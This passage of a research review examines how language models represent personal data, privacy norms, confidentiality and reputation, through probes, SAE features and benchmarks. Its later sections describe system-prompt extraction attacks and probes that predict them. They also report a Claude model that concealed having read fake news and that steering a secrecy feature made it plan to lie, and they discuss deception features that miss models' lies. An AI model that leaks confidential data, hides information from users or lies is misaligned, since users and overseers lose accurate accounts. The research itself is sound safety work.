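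Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, trained a mask that switches off as few neurons as possible while making the model forget personally identifiable information (PII). On the Enron data, this reduced a small GPT-Neo model's accuracy in reproducing memorised PII from 46% to 6%. In a second dataset, of court cases, they counted people, places, dates and laws as PII, and each category had largely its own neurons. Laws are not personal information, so the fact that the method also found neurons for them suggests that it locates memorised text of a given type.

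Switching off neurons also has side effects. In Chen and colleagues' court data, eliminating the memorised PII required masking about 3.5% of neurons, but the model began to lose other knowledge once the mask covered more than about 2%. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models* that protecting some private details can make others easier to extract. One likely reason is that neurons have several functions. Chang et al. (2024) report in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* that even successful localisation methods find neurons that aren't specific to one memorised passage.

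### PrivacyScalpel

SAE features are supposed to be more specific than neurons. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) used these features to stop Gemma2-2b and Llama2-7b from revealing email addresses. They fine-tuned both models on the Enron emails, then tried to extract addresses with 13,200 prompts such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is". The leakage rate, the share of prompts for which the model gave the correct address, was initially 5.15% for Gemma and about 3% for Llama.

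Frikha and colleagues first had to choose a layer of Gemma. They collected about 42,000 passages of general text, half of which contained an email address, and averaged each passage's activations over all its tokens. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to distinguish passages with an email address from those without. The probe on the tenth layer, which they number 9, did best, scoring 94.7%.

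That isn't much better than the first layer's 92.9%. Later layers can build on more processing of a text's meaning, so a signal about privacy should probably grow stronger after the first layer. A signal about @ signs and domain names would be available almost immediately. The labels came from a pattern-matching rule, which would by definition score 100% on this test. The probe therefore detects email addresses, whether they are published or secret.

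For the second step, Frikha and colleagues trained a k-sparse autoencoder on the chosen layer. This kind of SAE keeps the *k* most active features for each token (here 512 of 65,536) and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

The third step was to intervene while the model wrote its answer. For ablation, they ran 1,538 Enron passages containing email addresses through the model, ranked the features by how active they were from the start of each address, and set the top ones to zero. For steering, they computed a direction from text without email addresses to text with them, and moved the features in the opposite direction. The direction came from a probe in one version, a probe that used only the top-ranked features in another, and a difference of means in a third. They applied all edits only to the last token at each step of writing, to limit damage to the rest of the model's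 work.

To compare features with neurons, they also made the same edits directly to the activations, without an SAE. Utility in the table is average accuracy on three sets of general-knowledge and science questions.

| Model and edit | Leakage, with SAE | Utility, with SAE | Leakage, without SAE | Utility, without SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no edit | 5.15% | 58.5% | 5.15% | 58.8% |
| Gemma, ablate top 1,000 | 0.03% | 58.3% | 2.83% | 58.1% |
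| Gemma, ablate top 2,000 | 0.01% | 58.1% | 0.01% | 55.4% |
| Gemma, steer with top-feature probe | 0.00% | 58.2% | 0.03% | 58.1% |
| Gemma, steer with difference of means | 0.00% | 56.6% | 0.00% | 57.3% |
| Llama, no edit | 2.92% | 65.8% | 3.11% | 65.4% |
| Llama, ablate top 2,000 | 0.00% | 64.6% | 0.05% | 63.5% |

The edits nearly eliminated the leaks and only slightly reduced general knowledge. The SAE clearly helped with ablation. Removing 1,000 features from Gemma stopped almost all leaks, while removing 1,000 neurons stopped fewer than half, with similar utility. For steering, the SAE helped very little with the top-feature probe and made utility slightly worse with the difference of means.

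None of the three question sets in the utility test is about contact details, so the scores don't measure whether the edited model can still give a client the accountant's published email address. It probably can't, because Frikha and colleagues chose the features because they are active on email addresses in general. A good privacy edit would block the stalking victim's address but still let the model give out the accountant's.

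### Would a random edit work as well?

An email address counts as leaked only if the model reproduces it exactly, so almost any disturbance might reduce the leakage rate. When Frikha and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations at layer 20 with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, without removing any features, leakage fell from 5.15% to 3.27%. They take this as a sign that email information is less prominent in that layer, but reconstruction errors could also have caused the drop.

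Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*. They fine-tuned three models on artificial medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, and trained SAEs on three layers of each model. For each of the 36 combinations of model, layer and data type, they picked the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the correct detail, then compared it with random directions of the same strength.

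In 17 of the 36 cases, suppressing the chosen feature seemed to work. Only one of the 36, names in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, passed a stricter test, which also required the correct details to fall in the model's ranking of possible answers and the effect to be at least five times that of a random direction. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, random directions suppressed names more than the chosen feature did in all 50 test pairs. Random directions might be unusually disruptive because they don't resemble anything the model normally computes, so Lee and colleagues also tried the directions of 20 other features from the same SAE, and all 20 suppressed names more than the chosen feature did.

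These results don't refute PrivacyScalpel. Lee and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time and measured probabilities instead of trying to extract the data, while Frikha and colleagues removed up to several thousand features. PrivacyScalpel's high utility scores also suggest that its edits did not simply break the model. But without a comparison against random edits of the same size, it is unclear how much of the fall in leakage came from removing information about email addresses.

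### Is there one signal for identifying data?

Even if these features are real, they may not represent identifying data as a general category. In three of the nine layers Lee and colleagues examined, their procedure picked the same feature for names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, which looks like evidence for a general PII feature. But in the clearest example, a layer of Llama, the feature was about equally active on all four types, yet suppressing it affected names more than twice as much as the others. Suppressing most random features from the same SAE affected names even more.

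Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025), in *PATCH*, found better evidence that models use some of the same internal connections for different kinds of PII. They traced which connections in several small models help produce memorised names, locations and "race", a label that in their data includes nationalities. They then disabled the most important connections common to all three types. In GPT2-Medium, the share of the training data's PII that an attacker could extract fell from 8.5% to 1.2%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting text.

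But the shared connections might serve to recall any specific detail, whether or not it identifies someone. Hughes and colleagues used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which publishes its judgments, so much of what they count as a leak is already public. The Enron emails are public too. In these experiments, "private" in effect means "present in the training data and of a certain type", which would include the accountant's address.

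Models also seem to have a signal for producing PII that doesn't depend on memorized data. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) found directions that make a model more likely to write names, phone numbers or email addresses, with a separate set for each type. They learned these directions from text the models had generated, which mixed real details from the training data with invented ones. The share of real details made no consistent difference to how well the directions worked, so an email direction apparently makes a model more likely to write something that looks like an email address, whether or not the address is real. Subtracting the directions usually reduced leakage, by a factor of 1.08 to 5 in the experiments where the text stayed readable.

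There is good evidence that models represent the form of identifying data, and that detectors can often identify when a model is recalling a detail correctly, but neither finding shows that models have a concept of privacy. None of these studies compares its PII signal with a signal for toxicity or harm. Even if one found a difference, that would be weak evidence that models represent privacy separately. A feature for email addresses is probably distinct from one for insults, but a feature for dates probably is too, so being distinct from insults doesn't make a feature about privacy.

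A better test would keep the address the same and change only its status. In one set of texts, 14 Mill Lane would be an advertised office, and in another, the home of someone in hiding. Some texts should also have the victim give her address to the police, an appropriate disclosure, so that a probe can't succeed by reacting to the word "stalker". If a probe could still separate appropriate disclosures from violations, its signal could not come from the form of the address.

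## Whether a disclosure is appropriate

A model may recognise 14 Mill Lane as an address, or depression as a sensitive topic, without representing who ought to hear about it. To test whether models also represent when sharing is appropriate, researchers keep the information the same and change the recipient or the terms of sharing. Some ask the model for a judgement, some read its activations, and some give it a secret and observe what it does.

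### ConfAIde

Much of this work relies on ConfAIde, a test that Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023). Its four tiers get steadily closer to real situations.

| Tier | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of ten types of information, such as health or a social security number | Rate how sensitive people would find it |
| 2 | One of 98 descriptions that combine a type of information, an actor who collects it and a use | Rate how well this meets people's privacy expectations |
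| 3 | One of 270 stories in which X tells Y a secret, and Y later has a reason to tell Z | Write what Y should say to Z |
| 4 | One of 20 meeting transcripts in which colleagues discuss a secret about someone who joins later | Summarise the meeting for everyone, or list that person's tasks, without revealing the secret |

In one Tier 3 story, Emma has helped Oliver through a rare blood disease, and they have agreed to keep it secret. Jack then tells Emma that he has the same disease and is frightened. Hearing about Oliver might comfort Jack, but Oliver has not agreed to let Emma tell him. Mireshghallah and colleagues asked five people about each story, and in 261 of the 270 stories, most preferred a reply that kept the secret.

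GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with people's ratings in Tier 1, but only 0.10 in Tier 3. The Tier 3 figure is hard to interpret because people gave nearly the same answer to every story, which left little variation to correlate. How often the models leaked secrets is more informative. Mireshghallah and colleagues told the models to consider privacy norms and ran each story ten times. GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once in 22% of the stories, and ChatGPT did so in 93%.

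They also asked the models outright whether Y may share the secret with Z for the given reason. ChatGPT got only 4% of these questions wrong, so it seemed to recognize the norm that it broke in its replies. But the right answer is always "no", so a model that always said "no" would get a perfect score without recognizing any norm.

### Reading the norm from activations

In their study of contextual integrity, Wang and colleagues looked for a representation of the norm in four open-weight chatbots: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They built 500 pairs of scenarios from templates, covering ten types of information. The scenarios in a pair involve the same person and information but differ in the recipient and the transmission principle. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression either with a specialist to plan the treatment or with friends at a dinner party.

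Each scenario is placed in a template that asks whether the practice is acceptable and ends with the words "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is". Wang and colleagues saved the activation at the last token, just before the model would give its verdict. They then used two methods to look for a privacy direction, logistic regression and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and they applied it to the differences between the two activations in each pair.

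On these synthetic examples, the AUROC of the PCA direction rose from 0.53 in early layers to above 0.90 in later ones, and the logistic regression ranked the examples perfectly at its best layer. Every prompt ends with the same words, so the last token carries no information about the scenario until the model's layers have copied it there. Even a probe for the word "party" would probably score near chance in the early layers, so the rise by itself doesn't show that the models compute something abstract in their later layers.

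ConfAIde's Tier 2 is a better test because Wang and colleagues did not write it. One principal component scored 0.43 on it, slightly worse than guessing. Three components scored 0.77, and using five or ten did not raise the score. A logistic regression trained only on the synthetic pairs reached 0.84, which suggests it learned more than the quirks of their templates.

They conclude from these scores that no single direction captures contextual privacy. But a logistic regression also uses only one direction, and it did better than three principal components. The scores show that PCA chose a poor direction, but they don't rule out a good one.

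The likely culprit is a step in which they subtract the average difference before running PCA. That average is the difference-of-means direction. Suppose the first of two axes tracks appropriateness and the second tracks how medical the text is:

differences within two pairs: (5, 1) and (5, −1)

average difference: (5, 0)

what remains after subtracting it: (0, 1) and (0, −1)

PCA now returns the second axis, even though the pairs differ far more along the first. Randomly swapping the order within pairs would prevent this, but the paper's formula always subtracts the inappropriate case from the appropriate one. Some of the signal must have survived, since the direction did work on the synthetic pairs. Privacy may still involve several directions, but these PCA scores are weak evidence for that.

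### Norms or vocabulary?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models represent information type, recipient and transmission principle separately. For each parameter, they wrote 100 base scenarios and filled in each one with five values, which gave 500 examples. For example, the person asking about Jordan's chronic illness could be a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist.

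They then used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. Separating five groups takes at most four directions, so each parameter got a four-dimensional subspace. They projected each parameter's examples into all three subspaces and trained a classifier to identify which of the five values each example contained. The classifier was nearly perfect in a parameter's own subspace but scored 19% to 27% in the other two; guessing would score 20%.

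They take this as evidence that the models represent privacy according to the structure of contextual integrity. But the five values appear as words in the prompt. A model can tell "journalist" from "stranger" without representing what a journalist is allowed to know, and the labels don't record whether the disclosure is appropriate. Jordan has given explicit permission in the example, so disclosure to any of the five recipients may be appropriate. The same test would probably also find separate subspaces for colours and cities.

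Even the near-perfect scores may mean little. An activation has thousands of numbers, so with only 500 examples, discriminant analysis can usually separate any five groups, including random ones. Wang and colleagues describe fitting each subspace on all 500 examples before dividing them into training and test sets for the classifier, so the test examples had already influenced the subspace. Repeating the procedure with random labels would show how much this inflated the scores.

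A norm depends on how the parameters combine. A better test would use pairings like these, in which someone passes on a client's information:

| | The client's diagnosis | The client's tax return |
|---|---|---|
| **To the client's doctor** | Appropriate | Violation |
| **To the client's accountant** | Violation | Appropriate |

Each recipient and each type of information appears once in an appropriate disclosure and once in a violation. A classifier that adds up a weight for each word gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these four cases, whatever the weights are. To do well, a probe would have to detect whether the information is appropriate for the recipient.

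The 500 matched pairs don't have this property. Phrases such as "dinner party" and "casual conversation" can mark one side, and "treatment plan" the other. ConfAIde's Tier 2 may contain similar cues, because its descriptions vary in whether the use is commercial. A classifier that only counts words would show how much of the 0.84 such cues explain. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) illustrates the problem in probing whether a model needs an outside tool to answer a question. Linear probes could often read this from activations on arithmetic problems, but it was harder on factual questions, whose wording gives little hint of their difficulty.

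The wording of the judgement template matters too. In *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024) asked seven models to rate whether information flows were acceptable, then paraphrased the questions and reordered the answer options. Paraphrasing shifted the ratings considerably for every model except GPT-4o mini, and reordering the options had some effect on all seven. A probe that works with only one template may be detecting a judgement that would change under another.

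### Violations compared with acceptable cases

Zhang and colleagues used a more varied dataset, though without matched pairs. For each of Solove's 16 types of privacy problem, they took three to six cases from a privacy forum and had GPT-4o write 50 new ones in each of ten rounds, for a total of 8,000 texts. They then removed texts that overlapped too much in wording, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. The final dataset has 4,789 texts, all related to privacy, of which 3,771 describe violations and 1,018 do not.

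Since GPT-4o wrote the texts and also labelled them, the labels needed an outside check. Zhang and colleagues compared them with labels from Claude 3.5, had four people label 100 of the texts, and corrected inconsistent labels by hand. The agreement between the people and GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.82. Kappa is a measure that discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

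About 79% of the full dataset are violations. If the 100 texts had the same mix, two labellers labelling at random in those proportions would agree on about 67% of them (0.79² + 0.21²). A kappa of 0.82 would then mean actual agreement on about 94%, so the labels seem mostly sound.

The choice of comparison texts is the best part of this design. Both the violations and the acceptable cases involve private matters, so detecting the topic doesn't help to separate them. A probe trained to separate hospital leaks from weather reports would probably also flag a nurse briefing the next shift. The comparison is also closer to what a monitor would face in practice, since a medical chatbot handles private information all day and only a few of its disclosures are improper.

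The comparison still leaves other shortcuts. A hospital leak and parents with a baby monitor differ in setting, people and tone, and descriptions of violations may contain words such as "leaking" or "secretly". Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) dealt with a similar problem in *PrivacyLens*, a test of AI agents, by removing words like "sensitive" and "confidential" from their stories. Combining that filter with matched pairs and acceptable cases would make a stronger dataset than either of these two.

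Zhang and colleagues balanced the two groups, then for each layer trained a linear probe on four-fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy is highest in the middle and later layers, on a heat map with a scale from 60% to 90%. These scores are lower than those on the matched pairs, probably because these texts vary more. Holding out one of Solove's types for testing would show whether the signal extends to a new kind of violation.

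Some of the models did much worse when Zhang and colleagues asked them directly whether a text described a violation. On a balanced test, Llama-2-7B was right 50.9% of the time, and its F1 score suggests that it gave the same answer to nearly every text. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it was right 85% of the time. The model may have had the information before fine-tuning but been unable to express it. It may also have failed to answer in the right form, because it is a base model, not trained to follow instructions. The chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B scored 85.6% without this fine-tuning.

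*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of grammar, describes an intermediate check that uses the scores the model's own output layer gives to the possible answers, without training a new classifier. In a model with 14 billion parameters, a probe scored 1.00, while the output layer and the model's actual answers both scored 0.79. For privacy, researchers could compare the output layer's scores for "acceptable" and "unacceptable" at the end of a judgement template. If a probe did much better than the output layer, it would be extracting information that the model doesn't use even when asked for a verdict.

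### The gap between judging and acting

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models act on the norm. In one role-play, the model plays Cameron, whose colleague Alex has confided an eating disorder. At a team lunch, another colleague asks Cameron why Alex has been away so much. Llama-3.1-8B's leakage rate was 42.5% across 200 such role-plays.

In half of the 200 scenarios, though, sharing is appropriate. If all 85 leaks came from the other half, the model leaked in 85% of the cases where it should have withheld the information. But some of the 85 may be appropriate disclosures that the automated judge counted as leaks, because its published instructions state that the assistant should not reveal the information. If the judge received the same instructions for every scenario, they were wrong for half of them.

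ConfAIde's Tier 3 avoids this ambiguity because keeping the secret is the expected behaviour in every story. Wang and colleagues tested all four models on it.

| Model | Leaked the secret | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.1% | 70.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.5% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.7% | 30.4% |

Most of the remaining replies kept the secret without refusing. These rates depend heavily on the counting method. Mireshghallah and colleagues reported a leakage rate of 100% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot on the same stories. They took ten replies per story and counted a leak if any of them contained the name of the secret's owner. Wang and colleagues took one reply per story and had GPT-4o mini judge it.

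The size of the gap is also hard to judge, because the probe scores and the leakage rates measure different things. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) has the same problem in medicine. On cases written by doctors, a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, while the model's answers caught only 45% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points. But AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, and a model could rank them perfectly and still miss many hazards if its threshold for flagging them is too high.

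The gap seems to extend beyond privacy. *Privacy in Action* (2025) notes that researchers had already seen it on factual, political and ethical questions, where models chose the right answer from a list but failed to produce it in free text.

### Does a model judge when nobody asks?

Wang and colleagues attribute the leaks to a mismatch between representation and behaviour, not to a lack of awareness of the norm. But unlike the role-plays, the probe's prompts include a question about whether the disclosure is appropriate. If the models represent appropriateness only when asked about it, the probe detects a representation that is absent when they leak information.

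PrivacyLens suggests that this could well happen in small models. Shao and colleagues turned 493 privacy violations into short stories, and then into records of an AI agent at work. In one, an agent helps John write to his manager and finds a lunch with a recruiter in his calendar. When asked about the violations, Llama-3-8B recognised 88.8% from a one-sentence description, but only 31.4% from the more realistic full record. Its success on one-sentence descriptions is therefore weak evidence of what it represents while acting.

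This explanation fits GPT-4 less well. It recognised 97.6% of the violations when shown the full record, but leaked information in 26.4% of cases when it wrote the message itself. However, the right answer to every recognition question was "no", as in ConfAIde's direct questions.

*MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) removed that weakness with 1,026 pairs of cases. Each pair involves the same photo, which is appropriate to share in one case but not in the other. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged about 90% of the agent cases correctly, but when acting as an agent, it leaked the photo in 57% of those cases where it should have withheld it. The gap between judgment and action therefore isn't just a result of models answering "no" to everything.

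Wang and Zhang then told two models to check privacy norms before acting. Qwen3-VL-8B's image leak rate fell from 80% to 13%, and it still shared 90% of the images it was supposed to share. Mistral Large 3's leak rate fell from 82% to 30%, and it still shared 92% of the images it was supposed to share. General instructions to reason step by step worked less well. Qwen's leak rate was still 69%, while Mistral's was only 9%, but Mistral shared just 13% of the images it was supposed to share.

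These results could mean that models often don't judge whether a disclosure is appropriate until someone asks, or that they have already made the judgement and the question only gives it more weight.

Mireshghallah and colleagues read ChatGPT's step-by-step reasoning in the Tier 3 stories where it revealed the secret. In 51% of them, it acknowledged the importance of privacy and then revealed the secret anyway. In another 38%, it wrongly assumed that Z already knew the secret, which is a mistake about the facts rather than the norm. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a simpler version of the first failure in a grid world, where a model correctly stated that a wall blocked its way and still walked into it. In that study, a probe could easily read how decided the model was from its activations, but editing those activations did not reliably change its behaviour.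 Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did change privacy scores by adding their directions to activations, though this doesn't establish that the models normally rely on those directions.

Models may also represent one part of a norm better than another. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) simulates conversations in which one model holds private information and another tries to get it. Gemini 2.5 Flash always shared with the rightful recipient when the information was needed, and never shared when it wasn't needed and the asker had no relevant role. It was more likely to share inappropriately when the information was needed but the wrong person asked, such as a fellow student requesting the bank details that the billing office needs for a refund. The model may respond more to whether the information is needed than to who is asking. Examples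 like this would suit a probing study, because the topic and the need stay the same and only the recipient's entitlement changes.

The most direct test is to read the activations during the role-play, just before the model replies, without asking it for a verdict. If a probe still marks the disclosure as inappropriate when the model goes on to leak the information, the model represents the norm but fails to act on it. If the probe works only after a judgement question, the rival explanation is right. Zhang and colleagues seem to have given the models the texts alone, so their results offer some support for the first possibility. But those texts mostly describe what other people did, and a model may recognise someone else's indiscretion more easily than its own.

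A probe applied before the model starts its reply would also be unable to predict which runs of a prompt will leak. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5's violation rate across 40 tasks rose from 9.6% to 25.1% when each prompt was run five times, because the model leaked different details on different runs. Identical prompts produce essentially identical activations until the model writes its first word, so the probe would give the same result for every run. To predict a particular leak, researchers would have to keep reading the activations as the model writes.

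## Confidential instructions, secrets and damage to reputation

Some of the best evidence that researchers can predict a leak before a model writes anything comes from work on system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before a conversation starts. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) treats stealing a system prompt and stealing personal data as different aims, and notes that success at one does not prove success at the other.

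### Predicting the leak of a system prompt

In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined 212 system prompts with 44 known attacks to make 9,328 pairs. They collected 17 responses to each pair and labelled it a leak if any response revealed the main contents of the system prompt, even if translated or paraphrased. They used text overlap to detect literal leaks and a language model to detect indirect ones. GPT-4o leaked in 37% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B in 66%. Because the label covers all 17 responses, the probe only has to predict whether a leak is possible, not which response will contain it.

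For three open-weight models, they trained a logistic regression on activations at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. They kept about a fifth of the system prompts and a fifth of the attacks out of training. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model | Familiar system prompts and attacks | New system prompts | New attacks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
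| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.928 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.904 |

The probes' scores hardly fell on new material, unlike those of many harm probes, although Qwen-2.5-7B was tested on only eight new attacks. Probes with random weights scored about 0.5. The signal became clear about a third of the way through the layers, but its direction changed from layer to layer. When Dong and colleagues applied the Qwen-2.5-32B probe one layer lower, its AUROC on new prompts and attacks dropped to 0.29, which means it mostly ranked the cases backwards.

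Dong and colleagues call what the probe detects an "intent" to leak. A simpler explanation is that the probe detects attacks, since many of them succeed. Their detection test on Qwen-2.5-7B allows a rough check. It used 1,484 attacks and 3,392 ordinary queries, and 1,026 of these inputs led to leaks. If only attacks caused leaks, a perfect attack detector would flag all 1,484:

precision = 1,026 / 1,484 = 0.69

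recall = 1

F1 = 2 × 0.69 × 1 / (0.69 + 1) = 0.82

The probe's F1 was 0.90, with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.89, which implies about 90 false alarms. Even if all of these were failed attacks, the probe correctly left about 80% of the 458 failed attacks unflagged. It therefore seems to predict which attacks will work, perhaps by recognising system prompts that are easy to extract or by detecting that the model is about to refuse. It also outperformed a language model that read the finished responses, which had an F1 of 0.86, and searches of the responses for the system prompt's text, which reached 0.77 at best.

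This does not establish that the probe detects confidentiality. The system prompts came from a public collection and covered tasks such as translation and programming. The labels record whether the model revealed its instructions, not whether it was supposed to keep them secret, so a probe that detects when the model is about to repeat earlier text could score just as well. A fairer test would use each system prompt twice, once with an order to keep it secret and once with permission to share it, and check whether the activations differ for the same user request.

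Some of the same researchers later developed LeakGauge, a detector that needs no access to activations (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *The Model's Tell*). It adds a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the end of the input and measures the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a risk score. Across 11 open-weight models, the AUROC was at least 0.94, even with new attacks and new confidential text. But the task was easier than predicting leaks, because LeakGauge only had to tell attacks from ordinary questions, whether or not the attacks worked.

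The same study provides causal evidence, since steering Llama-3.1-8B along a leakage direction changed both the risk score and how much the model disclosed. But steering along a direction for repeating earlier text would presumably have the same effect.

### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law offers labels that are closer to a duty of confidence. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) tested 26 facts that matter in disputes over secrets such as a chemical formula or a network of suppliers. These facts include whether the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, knew the information was confidential, or could have found it in public sources. Some, such as whether the owner placed restrictions on outsiders who received the information, resemble the transmission principle in contextual integrity.

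Language models wrote and labelled about 7,900 short passages, and a human check of 220 confirmed 217 of the labels. Linear probes on three small models then identified every fact with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Most of the comparison passages were also about trade secrets, so the probes could not have scored this well by recognising the topic alone. But a classifier that only counted words and pairs of adjacent words was also nearly perfect, so the high scores may reflect phrases such as "signed an agreement".

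Zhang and Ashley also looked for single SAE features that identify each fact. The best feature for each fact scored between 0.86 and 1.00, compared with an average of 0.53 to 0.58 for random sets of five features. Some features recur in their list of the best ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, what appears to be the same feature is the best one for both "the information could be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant reverse-engineered it". The two facts are legally distinct, so the feature probably tracks the topic of reverse engineering.

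Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B each have a more promising repeated feature, which seems to be the best indicator both that information was available from public sources and that its owner had disclosed it in a public forum. This feature may represent public availability, which would be useful for judging confidentiality. But Zhang and Ashley did not test whether changing a feature would change the models' answers, and their labels do not record whether a disclosure was wrong.

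### Features for secrecy

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found the best-known SAE feature for secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet and labelled it "secrecy or discreetness". The passages that activate it most strongly include a conversation about covert military operations, a remark about donating to a synagogue under a false name, and a complaint about secret court orders. The feature seems to respond to secrecy as a subject, whether the secret is sinister, generous or official. Templeton and colleagues also list features for spying on someone and for obtaining information by covert observation, but these concern acquiring information rather than keeping it secret.

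They did test whether the secrecy feature affects behaviour, by fixing its activity at five times the highest level they had observed. Claude, reasoning in a scratchpad, then planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. The feature can therefore influence behaviour, at least at a strength it would not normally reach. They also built a steering vector for secrecy from a few example texts, but it had no useful effect. They caution that vectors based on more examples might do better.

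Planning to lie is a poor example of confidentiality. A doctor could protect a patient's privacy by lying ("I've never met her"), but could also do so honestly by saying "I can't discuss my patients". Strengthening this feature might reduce leaks by making the model less honest, and Templeton and colleagues group it with deception and manipulation.

Later work has not filled this gap. Anthropic's report on testing Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) describes a feature for "holding back one's true thoughts". An early version of the model searched the web and received fake news stories about Anthropic closing one of its research teams amid a scandal. The feature was active when the model then answered the user as if it had not seen them. It was also active when the model silently ignored an instruction, planted in its input, to write in capital letters. That instruction was not really a secret, so the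 feature seems to mark withholding of any kind. Anthropic monitored the feature in these conversations but did not report changing it to see whether the model would become more open.

Features with similar labels have proved unreliable. Anthropic found that a "fraud/deception" feature also fired when users asked the model to play a human character for harmless purposes. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) gave models a reason to lie and found that features automatically labelled "deception" rarely fired when the models lied. Steering with more than 100 such features did not prevent the lies. These results are preliminary and concern lying rather than confidentiality, but a monitor for secrets would face the same problems if it relied on a feature's label.

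A secret's content is also easy to confuse with its status as a secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) examines models trained to hide something, such as the word "gold" or the user's gender. SAE features related to gold or to the female gender were active even though the models did not mention these topics. This could help an auditor discover what a model is hiding, but the same features would presumably be active in an open conversation about gold.

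### Damage to reputation

No published probe, steering-vector or SAE study appears to focus on defamation, gossip, embarrassment, scandal or reputational risk. Templeton and colleagues' list of safety-related features includes insults, slurs and sarcastic praise, but nothing about reputation. That list is only a selection, and public catalogues of SAE features may well contain one labelled "scandal", though a label alone is weak evidence of what a feature represents.

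General harm probes cannot replace this missing research. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish 55 kinds of harmful request, including employment scams and data theft, from ordinary instructions, using ten prompts for each kind. In almost every layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the probes' weights. A defamation probe trained this way would probably detect harmful requests in general and reveal little about how the model represents reputation.

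Models can label text as defamatory. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 continue a document analysing the fake news stories, the model called them "entirely false, defamatory information about Anthropic". But the features Anthropic reported for the original conversation concerned manipulated inputs, withholding and fake explanations, so they don't show whether the model represented reputational damage when it left the stories out.

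Defamation is also narrower than damage to reputation. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) explains that in English law it means publishing false information that tends to damage someone's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person. The victim can be a company. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that libel does not require intent to harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a defamation complaint by the activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that Meta's Llama falsely said he had joined the January 6 riot at the US Capitol and been arrested.

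### What a reputation feature would have to separate

Suppose a chatbot makes one of these statements about Ruth Hale, a local councillor.

| Statement | Reveals something private? | False? | Could damage her reputation? | Toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True and public scandal:** "A court convicted Hale of taking bribes." | No | No | Yes | No |
| **True but private fact:** "Hale is in treatment for alcoholism." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
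| **False accusation:** "A court convicted Hale of taking bribes." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Insult with no factual content:** "Hale is a pathetic worm." | No | Neither true nor false | Hardly | Yes |

A reputational damage feature should respond to the first three statements, and a defamation feature only to the false accusation. A privacy feature should respond only to the statement about alcoholism, and a toxicity feature only to the insult.

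The public scandal and the false accusation have the same wording, so a model can separate them only if it has information about Hale. A monitor might combine a probe for damaging claims with a signal for invented details, such as the classifier He and colleagues built for personal data. This monitor would miss a false rumour memorised from the training data, because the model would be recalling it accurately. In English law, someone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its original author.

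A probe for damaging claims could also detect bad news or words about crime instead. "Hale broke her leg" is bad news but does not harm her reputation, while "Hale's restaurant serves frozen food as fresh" does harm it without mentioning a crime. Another useful pair is "Hale caught Grant taking bribes" and "Grant caught Hale taking bribes", which contain the same words, so a probe would have to use word order to identify whose reputation is at risk.

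Some cases would be harder, even for a probe that passed these tests. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of safety filters, includes a realistic but fictional press release about a politician's scandal, a harsh restaurant review based on a real but unverifiable visit, and an exposé that relies on anonymous tips. In another case, a user wants a letter demanding that a blogger remove rumours of adultery. The letter is meant to protect someone's reputation, but it may have to repeat the rumours.

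## Comparing privacy signals with toxicity and general harm signals

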